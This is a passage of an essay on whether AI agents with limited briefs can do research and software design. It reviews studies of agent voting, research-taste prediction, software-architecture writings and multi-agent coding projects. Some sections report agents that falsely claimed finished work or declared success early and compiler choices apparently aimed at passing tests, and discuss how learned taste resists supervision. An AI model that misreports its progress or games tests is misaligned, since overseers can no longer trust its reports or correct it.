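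Byrnes's colleague at the meeting speaks up because they can tell that last week's failure is relevant to the new proposal. The agent with the information about the dam has no such cue, because nobody has told it that the river is high or that the other agents have different information. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their score on the three tasks to only 36.7%, and asking them to share all their information raised it to 46.7%.

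Forced disclosure works by giving every agent the full context, so the knowledge is no longer divided. Agents can easily share 11 short facts this way, but they can't share a year of laboratory notes. A milder rule looks more promising for divided work. For two rounds, each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then all the agents weighed the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and the scores of two Gemini models rose above 70%. However, with so few facts, two rounds may be enough to share most of them. The result shows that a good procedure can make agents share what they know, but not that they could choose well among thousands of facts.

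### A million moves without an error

An extreme division of work has also succeeded. MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting positions. The system repeated the call for each move, counting each reply as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

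The voting is what makes this possible. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, then the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 calls. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If the winning answer must lead by three votes (k = 3), the chance of a wrong decision on any move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 99.9%. Longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move, because the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves.

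MAKER succeeds where the hidden-profile groups fail because a known rule determines every move, so each worker's brief includes everything it needs. Each worker can get the right answer alone, so its mistakes are mostly random and the other workers outvote them. In the shelter task, no agent starts with enough information, and all of them have the same misleading facts. If they voted at the start, most would confidently choose the wrong place.

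Voting can fail even when the models have complete instructions. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces on a line must swap places. With 11 pieces in each block, separate calls to OpenAI's o4-mini, with voting on each move, solved the puzzle 76% of the time. With 13, they never solved it, although the solution takes only 195 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake, so extra votes only confirmed it. Different models made errors on different moves, which suggests that a mixed group might catch some of these errors.

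A little more context also helped. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it. A bad move sometimes led to a contradiction later, and the model could then correct the move. Although the workers still saw only a small part of the solution, this raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2's with 15 pieces from zero to 100%.

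In both puzzles, the researchers put the strategy into every prompt. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* distinguishes following a plan (execution) from coming up with one (insight), and its million moves test only execution. Voting on insights would be harder because two good plans rarely match word for word and because the model may not be right more often than it is wrong.

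## Research taste: choosing problems and approaches

Research taste is skill at judging which problems, approaches and results are worth pursuing before the evidence is available. In *Research Taste*, Robertson (2025) calls it an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. If it is only an intuition, a brief cannot convey it. Ought's volunteers and the agents that Kim and colleagues tested hardly needed it, because somebody else had chosen their problems.

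Taste is easier to test in parts. Suppose a team wants a language model to admit when it does not know an answer. Somebody has to decide whether the problem deserves a year of work. The team thinks of two methods, can try only one, and has to predict which will work. In the first run, the unmodified model scores far below what other laboratories report, and somebody has to notice that this is probably a bug. After three weeks without progress, somebody has to decide whether to stop.

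These judgements seem to need different kinds of knowledge. Choosing a problem seems to need the widest view, because a problem's value depends on what everyone else in the field is doing. Someone who knows how similar methods have fared might need only good descriptions of the two methods to make a prediction. To notice the odd score, a worker needs one number to compare it with. The decision to stop depends more on the project than on the field, including how well the team has tested its idea and how much money is left.

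### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two methods from AI conference papers did better on more benchmarks. For each pair, the model was given the research goal and a summary of each method without its results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's original training data ended.

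The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 with the search tool but without the extra training. A model got credit only if it picked the right winner with the two summaries in both orders. Under that rule, random guessing would score 25%, and a model that chose consistently but for irrelevant reasons would score about 50%.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers, most of whom had published on the topic, judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The system got 29 pairs right. The researchers' majority vote got 22, which is no better than guessing. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked after the scores were known, raises the researchers' total to 27. Much of the system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote could be luck, so the result on the full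 test is stronger evidence that a model can predict well from a short description. The researchers knew their fields but predicted poorly from the same descriptions. In their own work they could have run a quick trial or questioned a colleague, and much of an expert's taste may depend on being able to.

A much smaller model can learn to make such predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and used them to train and test a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1% under the same strict scoring, against 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. But the training and test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years. On 705 newer pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the smaller model lost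 its advantage, scoring 45.7% against GPT-5's 46.0%. The new pairs were probably harder for both models.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predict which had more citations. They used citations as a measure of influence. Training raised the model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 achieved without this training. Training still added 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers had ties to the same professor or covered very similar topics, so the model had learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

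However, authors write abstracts after doing the work, so this model was judging results as well as ideas. Citations are also a doubtful measure of worth. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, found that leading models were bad at predicting from summaries how fast a paper gathers citations, and suggested that citation speed may be a flawed measure of taste.

### Good guesses without good reasons

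Models trained this way are better at choosing than at explaining their choices. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to right answers. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it was trained on outcomes alone. They suspect that the model's reasoning was too poor to learn from. In Mule and colleagues' experiments, the version that did best on Wen's test pairs often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

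Taste learned from thousands of outcomes resembles the tacit knowledge Polanyi described, and it weakens Ought's argument that dividing work lets people supervise each step. A worker with this kind of taste is hard to supervise even if its task is small. People can measure how often it is right, but they cannot tell much about why it prefers one idea to another. If it had learned to favour some ideas for a bad reason, its written explanations might not show this.

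### Choosing a problem and a way to attack it

Nobody has a list of the problems most worth choosing, so researchers compare models' choices with people's. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers people published in 2026, using how closely those papers matched each other as the standard. The agents reached about 26% of that standard for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

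Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the field the agents could see. Some agents got only a definition of the area, and others got a single topic. A third group got a map of the whole area, with its most common tasks and methods and how crowded each was. A fourth group had topics and could read one another's proposals. The agents with the map came last at matching the literature that people cited in 19 of 24 settings. Adding more agents did not help much, since even with up to 17 times as many proposals they remained far below the human level.

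The agents matched human problems much more often than human approaches. One human paper addressed the delay that occurs when a model made of many specialised parts, called experts, has to load some of them from slower memory. It retrained the component that selects experts so that it favoured recently used ones. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next. Both approaches sound sensible in a sentence. Human researchers also disagree about approaches. Among human papers on automated research, one paper's problem matched another's 19% of the time, and its approach less than 5% of the time.

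A mismatch with human papers could therefore be a sign of originality. To test this, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals, without being told which were which. They gave AI proposals 58 out of 100 for presentation, close to the 62 for human papers, but only 50 for expected success, against 71. AI proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success. The comparison between AI proposals and human papers favours the papers, because failed ideas rarely get published. The reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written. None of the six models tested was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

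Choosing a project's next step might be easier, since the worker doesn't have to survey a field. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models a brief containing a project's goal, the hypotheses tested and the main results. The models then chose between a next step that the project's own researchers had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw the options in both orders, and the models picked the researchers' choice both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases. In a small trial, ten people who saw each pair in only one order picked it in 61.1% of their answers. The two results are not directly comparable, but neither people nor models could reliably identify the researchers' choice from the brief. The researchers may have known something that was not in the brief, or both options may have been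 good.

Experts often disagree even when they read the same text. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After they had talked in pairs, their strongly confident judgements agreed with those of outside researchers 68% of the time. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading. The researchers had no firm, shared sense of which proposals were good, and some of their agreement came from exchanging views, which counts against the premise that one person must make these judgements.

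Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner, on which they estimated researchers' accuracy at 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and other leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were near chance. Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its motivating question. On 18 pairs that shared a question, models did 17 points better when they weren't shown it. The sample is small, but the result shows how the question in a brief can mislead a worker about what matters.

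### Ideas that lost their lead

Proposals can also mislead experts. In an earlier study, researchers had rated ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, chosen at random from within the topics they preferred. They spent about 100 hours on each idea, and a new group of reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

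| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further between proposal and finished project than scores for the human ideas, on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects this difference could be chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges, but leaving those projects out did not change the result.

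The first reviewers were experts with a wide view of the field, but they had no experimental results and still overrated the AI ideas. This supports a different division of labor, in which many workers run small trials and someone then chooses among the ideas.

Nobody has repeated this exact experiment with current models, but reviewers in *IdeaTaste* found the same weakness in newer ones, whose proposals read well but seemed unlikely to succeed. Models may also be poor at spotting such ideas. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 leading models could tell if the methods in 1,099 real proposals were sound. Zhong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

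### Odd results and dead ends

To notice an odd result, a worker has to know what to expect and has to take the result seriously. A brief can supply the expectation, for example by giving the score that other laboratories got. It is harder for a brief to cover a surprise that nobody anticipated, such as the terrorist's job at the stock exchange that the CrowdIA workers passed over. Even a worker who has all the necessary information may not take a result seriously. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which AI agents did chemistry tasks, such as working out what was in a mystery solution. The agents could order experiments, but they ignored some of the evidence they got back.

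The best evidence on knowing when to stop comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

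The agents began well, with directions much like those of the original researchers, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft, they added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

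These agents had the whole question and all their own files, so a narrow brief cannot explain the failure. The AI reviewers saw less of the project, but they raised many of the problems that the human researchers later found, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. In this case the reviewers were better judges of whether the research was good enough, and the agent in charge failed to act on their judgement.

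Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Research & Development World reports that Kirgis's team could not fully test Fable 5, because it is deliberately limited on advanced AI research tasks. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than all of these models, so the failures may already be less common.

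### Learning the saxophone from notes

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks the main obstacle is how models learn. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, and the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel argues that nobody could learn to play this way, however good the notes were. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things over time, which a model that starts afresh each session cannot do.

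In Patel's saxophone class, each student has a limited turn and leaves written instructions for the next. If research taste is like playing the saxophone, such instructions cannot pass it on. They fail for the saxophone because players adjust as they hear each note, in ways that depend on their own lips and breath, so even perfect instructions would describe what worked for someone else. Copies of an AI model don't have that problem, because what works for one copy should work for the next.

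Patel's examples from his own work are less convincing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid hard-won improvements because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them. A fuller summary could have prevented this. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs but improved once it had seen how he rewrote them. Patel says the model loses this grasp of his style when the session ends, but it could read his rewrites at the start of the next one. A record that includes the examples themselves should lose less than one that only describes them.

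Baig and colleagues tested how much taste models can learn from written material. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% when it saw the scoring guide that the human researchers had used. Adding examples of the researchers' judgements did not raise it further. Examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 worse, and some models used them to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. With 92 pairs these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that explicit standards are easier to convey in writing than a feel for good ideas.

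Wen's system got that feel from 6,000 outcomes. One model had to receive all of that feedback, but it did not have to gather it. It learned from the published results of experiments that many research teams had run, and every copy of the model then has the skill. The saxophone analogy is therefore misleading here. In Patel's terms, each new student would arrive having already done all the earlier students' practice.

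That works for feedback from past research, but a project also produces its own feedback. In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that developers could train models in much the same way. He thought models were worse at checking their own work and needed more examples, but that these were differences of degree. Another respondent expected developers to start with something crude, such as retraining a model weekly and later daily on data from its work. A model retrained daily on one project would carry that project's history from task to task, however short its briefs were. It would no longer be a bounded worker, and the safety benefit of limiting what each worker knows would largely disappear.

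### What a trained model already knows

AI models have general background knowledge, so to that extent the premise that a bounded worker has only its brief is false for them. The 8-billion-parameter model that Mule and colleagues trained was given a research goal and two short descriptions and could not look anything up, yet it got 67.5% of Wen's pairs right. Anything else it used must have been in its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Grimm's one-word explanation, "traffic", also relied on the listener's background knowledge.

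A model's background knowledge seems to matter. Wen and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Its original training data ended in September 2021, and they suspect it lacked recent knowledge of AI research, although it was also a weaker model in general. But newer knowledge does not guarantee better ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, two models trained before 2026 matched more of that year's human ideas than did four newer models whose training data might have included the papers themselves.

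A worker can look up some of what it doesn't know, but it may have to read a lot. On 600 of Wen's pairs, GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored 42.0% with no search tool. It scored 38.8% when it could read the abstracts of related papers, because the abstracts made it favour older ideas. With question-specific summaries of the full papers, it scored 53.0%.

Training on published work doesn't cover the details of the project a worker has just joined, such as last week's failed run or the faulty labels in one of the team's datasets. So for an AI model, the objection depends on whether those details fit in a brief. Sometimes they easily do. When the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped their best directions, the important facts were that the test data were small or artificial and that more than five days and most of the money remained. All of that could have been explained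 to a new worker in a paragraph. It would be harder to brief a worker on a detail that nobody had thought to record, like the failed attempt that Byrnes's colleague remembers at the meeting.

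## Designing large systems

Large programs are full of details that nobody thought to record. Software engineers argued about who needs to know them decades before AI agents could write code, and they made strong cases for both the standing objection and the reply to it.

### Conceptual integrity

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that conceptual integrity, meaning that all parts of a system follow the same ideas, is the most important consideration in design. People who have learned one part of such a system can guess how the next will behave. Brooks would leave out a good feature that did not fit those ideas. He concluded that the design has to come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds".

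Brooks's main evidence was his own mistake on OS/360. The manager of the project's ten architects said they could write the specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his people could do it on time, and would otherwise have nothing to do. Brooks gave the programmers the job. They finished three months late, and their specifications were much worse. Brooks estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to the debugging. This is one manager's account of one project, and the architects' ten-month estimate was never tested.

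Brooks wanted a few people to control a system's architecture, by which he meant the complete specification of what the user sees. He did not think they had to understand the whole system. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned to read a wristwatch can also read a church clock, whatever is inside. IBM sold about nine models of the System/360 that shared one architecture but were quite different inside. The architects had to be able to suggest some way of building each feature, but the builders were free to choose another.

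Writing the specification was harder to divide. About ten people contributed ideas to the System/360 manual, but only two wrote it, because the writing involved "a host of mini-decisions". One was how the machine should set its condition code, a short record of how an operation turned out. None of these decisions was important enough for a meeting, but they had to be consistent. If ten people had written separately, users could have had to remember ten different rules, even if each writer's choices were sensible.

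### The theory behind a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it, and that the code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why they wrote it that way, and how best to change it to do something new. The last ability is close to holistic understanding, since it means answering questions whose answers are not in the documents.

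Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and received the annotated code, long design notes and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that would have worked but made no use of features of the compiler that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many patches had been added around it that it was no longer effective.

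Naur concluded that recovering a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team should usually discard the old code and start afresh. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995), Brooks recalled about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another. Every new team in effect started over, even with good documentation, advanced designs and some of the original staff.

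These cases are strong evidence that an understanding of the whole does not fit in a short brief, because the newcomers had far more than a brief and still missed important things. They are weaker evidence that one person must understand everything. In Naur's account, a whole team can have the theory. Group B also finished its compiler, although its members did not fully understand the design. It was enough that people who did understand it read their proposals.

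Naur thought that a theory cannot be written down because good changes depend on noticing resemblances. A programmer has to see that a new demand is like something the program already does, and Naur thought such judgements could no more be reduced to rules than judgements about whether faces or tunes are alike. This is a good argument against instructions that a worker follows mechanically, but it does not show that a skilled reader could never see the resemblance by studying the code. Group B's failure shows that a motivated reader can miss it, but an AI model has already learned from a great many other compilers before it studies a new one.

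### Parts that interact weakly

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and problem-solving, gave an influential account of why people can understand complex systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

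Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he loses much less work when the phone rings. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. Bounded workers are like watchmakers who are constantly interrupted, so they depend heavily on parts that stay finished when a worker leaves.

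Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. He illustrated this with a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature, while the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, anyone predicting a room's temperature needs only one reading from each of the other rooms. In general, each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others.

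This weakens the argument from counting interactions. If the interactions between groups are weak, a few summary figures can stand in for most of them, even if they make up most of the possible interactions. A brief can then be short without leaving out much that matters.

Simon also saw that such outlines cannot show a detailed link between a small piece of one part and a small piece of another, such as the effect of a single track on train delays. He suspected, too, that we might not understand, or even notice, complex systems that lack this layered structure. In that case, nearly decomposable systems may seem more common than they are.

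### Choosing the boundary

Software designers can choose where the connections between parts are weak. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, the software engineer David Parnas discusses two colleagues whose teams were writing a compiler and a database. Both programs used a control block, a table of data with an agreed layout. The layout changed, but the compiler team kept using the old one, so the two products failed when combined.

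Parnas's remedy was to hide the table in a separate module and have the teams share only a specification of the module's interface. If the table keeps a record's length in its third position and the compiler reads that position directly, the compiler's programmers must know about every change to the layout. If the compiler instead calls an operation named "length", whoever moves the entry only has to update that operation, and the compiler team doesn't need to know. The specification must still give the unit of length, characters or bytes, because a compiler written for the wrong unit will fail.

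Parnas divided a program into five modules and assigned four students from a class of 20 to each, with limited information about the other modules. Each student wrote a version of their module from its specification. These versions could be combined into 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs, and the class tested 25 and got them working. Independent workers could therefore build parts that fitted together. But somebody had already chosen and specified the modules, and the standing objection is about that part of the job.

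The OS/360 project had taken the opposite approach and given every programmer the full project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. In 1975 Brooks called Parnas's idea a "recipe for disaster". Twenty years later he wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong", although he thought either approach could fail. Programmers who cannot see behind an interface may misunderstand what it does. Brooks had changed his mind about how much programmers should see, which is a separate question from how many people should write the specification.

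### Agents that make conflicting choices

The same dispute returned when companies began to build teams of coding agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued against such teams on behalf of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigned the background produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the agent assigned the bird produces one that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine them.

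Giving both agents the full original request might prevent these misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still clash in visual style, because neither agent can see what the other is doing. Yan concluded that agents should share their full histories, including the actions they took, and that designers should remember that every action carries implicit decisions, which can conflict with those of other agents. He recommended a single agent working in one continuous sequence, with a second model to condense its history when it gets too long.

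Yan's implicit decisions are much the same as Brooks's mini-decisions. A style guide in both briefs would fix the game, but the guide's author would have to foresee which choices might clash, and a real product involves far more such choices. Yan offered this as a lesson from experience and gave no measurements.

### One writer and many readers

Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan reported that some teams of agents had begun to succeed. He still thought that having agents write in parallel was mostly a bad idea. The successful teams mainly used a single writer, so many agents could gather information or review the work but only one could change the product.

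Cognition had its clearest success with a separate agent that reviews each change Devin writes to a program. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes. Yan says that this works best when the reviewer starts without any of Devin's context. It has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an instruction that Devin followed. It also avoids the decline in performance that comes with a long history.

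A bounded worker finds the problems, but the coder has more context, so it uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which reports to act on. Without that filter, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or start work that nobody requested.

These figures come from Cognition, which sells both the coder and the reviewer. Yan does not say how many of the reports were false alarms or how much worse the reviewer does when it shares the coder's context. The result also covers a different kind of mistake from the one in Naur's story. A logic error is wrong whatever the larger plan is, so a newcomer can often spot it. Group A caught additions that worked but spoiled the design, and could do so because its members knew the design well.

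In another of Cognition's experiments, the writer was a cheaper model, SWE-1.5, which could consult a stronger one when it got stuck. SWE-1.5 was bad at recognising when it needed help and at choosing what to ask, and this limited the quality of the whole system. Cognition got better results by sending the stronger model the writer's entire context with a broad question, such as what to do next. The writer then has much less need to choose the right question, but the adviser is no longer a bounded worker. Cognition also found that pairs of strong models did well.

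Yan also describes going beyond the single-writer arrangement on larger jobs, where a manager agent gives pieces of the work to other Devins. Managers with little knowledge of the code gave instructions that were too detailed, and wrote as if their workers had information that only the manager had seen. Agents did not pass on discoveries that should have changed another agent's work unless Cognition made a special effort to have them do so. The equivalent in Byrnes's hardware project would be the engineer working on the algorithm never hearing about a problem with the laser.

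### A browser and a compiler

Two projects in early 2026 went against Yan's advice and let many agents write at once. In January the software company Cursor presented FastRender, a web browser that Cursor's chief executive said "kind of works" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026). In February Carlini described a compiler for the programming language C that agents had written at Anthropic for just under $20,000 (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*).

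| | Web browser | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 |
| Duration | About a week for the longest run | Two weeks |
| Size | More than a million lines | About 100,000 lines |
| Who chose the tasks | Planning agents | Each agent for itself |
| Main checks | Web standards, screenshots and the Rust compiler | Test suites and GCC, an established compiler |

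Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, described several failed arrangements in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept declaring success too early. Twenty agents of equal rank, coordinating through a shared file, spent most of their time waiting to edit it. They also made mostly small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems. Lin then put one agent in charge of planning, assigning, reviewing and merging everything. It became overwhelmed, did some of the workers' jobs itself and reported that it had finished when it had not.

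In the version that worked, a root planner was responsible for the whole browser but wrote no code. It could give a slice of the project to another planner, which could divide its slice again. Each worker took one task, had no information about the larger system and did not communicate with other workers. When it finished the task, it sent the planner that had requested it a note on what it had done and anything surprising or worrying it had found. Planners changed their plans as these notes arrived.

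This is close to a tree of isolated workers, although every worker had a copy of all the code. The planner at the top was responsible for the whole, but it could not have read everything that hundreds of workers were writing. Lin also tried an agent that checked and merged all the work, but removed it because it held up the other agents.

In an interview for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said he chose a browser because it is complex but well specified, and because people can see how well it works. The agents had copies of the official web standards and often cited them in their code. They also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. Most changes did not conflict, because the planners had given workers separate areas. Lin tolerated small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon. Earlier, when he required every change to be perfect, one mistake could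 stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once.

The standards and screenshots did not reveal the worst problems. The first version displayed simple pages, but its architecture could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his own specification. Agents told to implement the standards got absorbed in obscure features, and they neglected speed until Lin imposed time limits. One agent needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished building theirs, so it imported a third-party one.

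Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because the components depended too tightly on one another. The firm used its own commercial tool, and Cursor had never meant the browser for outside use. Still, Simon's argument requires components that depend only loosely on one another, and tight dependence means each new worker has to know more about the rest of the code.

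The browser is mixed evidence for Naur's view. Its workers were always newcomers, yet Lin reports that they could still understand the code and make progress, which Naur would not have expected. The code's poor maintainability looks more like his account of what happened to group B's compiler. In a later run, however, the agents split the browser into many self-contained packages. This badly broke the code, but they had it working again within days.

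### How the compiler held together

The compiler project had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name, and the others left that task alone. Each session started without memory of earlier ones and relied on progress notes. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each one could be claimed as its own task.

Dividing the work among agents stopped working when they tried to compile Linux, whose core contains many files that have to work together. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If Linux failed, an agent could narrow down which of those files was responsible. This let different agents look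 for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to test combinations.

In effect, Carlini turned one large problem into a nearly decomposable one. He had been watching the whole project and put most of his effort into tests and other feedback for the agents, so his understanding of the problem reached them through the tests rather than their briefs. This is good evidence that a shared record can convey some of that understanding, but Carlini was the one who saw that the problem needed to be divided differently.

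Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, examined the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that its subsystems fitted together well and had good design notes. The first major addition to the code set out the basic architecture. That suggests an early session made the main design decisions and later ones filled in the details, which is roughly how Brooks thought a project should work. The design was also a textbook one, and later agents had learned in training how compilers are usually structured, so they needed much less explanation than they would have for an unfamiliar design.

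The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux for three processor families. But even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none. New features and fixes often broke features that already worked. One piece of Linux's start-up code had to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60, so GCC was used for that piece instead. Lattner thought some design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and he saw nothing new in the design.

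### Specifications that already existed

Yan called both projects exciting but objected that each had a simple, checkable measure of success, which most real software lacks. Lin's reasons for choosing a browser support this objection. So does the pattern of defects, since the agents did best where they had a test or a standard and worst on qualities such as speed and ease of maintenance, which nobody measured at first.

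Brooks's definition of architecture makes the objection more precise. He wrote that a compiler's architecture is the manual for its programming language. For C, that manual had existed for decades, and the web standards do much the same for a browser. Both teams were therefore implementing an architecture that other people had settled, which Brooks had always thought many people could do. He quoted the leader of a Cornell University group that built a PL/I compiler, who said they left the language unchanged because debating improvements would have taken all their effort.

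A project with a checkable goal can still be hard to divide. All 16 agents could see from the Linux test that something was wrong, but not where. A browser's parts also interact strongly, since a change to the rules for text can move everything else on the page. The two projects are good evidence that workers with small tasks can implement such a system once its outward behaviour is settled, but much weaker evidence about whether a group could settle that behaviour. A single agent would also struggle to judge a design that nobody could test, and neither project compared a team with one agent on the same budget.

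The standards didn't cover some decisions about the browser, and people made many of them. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, so Lin and his colleagues studied the results and rewrote the instructions before the next one. In this way they decided how much speed mattered and which outside libraries the agents could use.

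## Writing long documents

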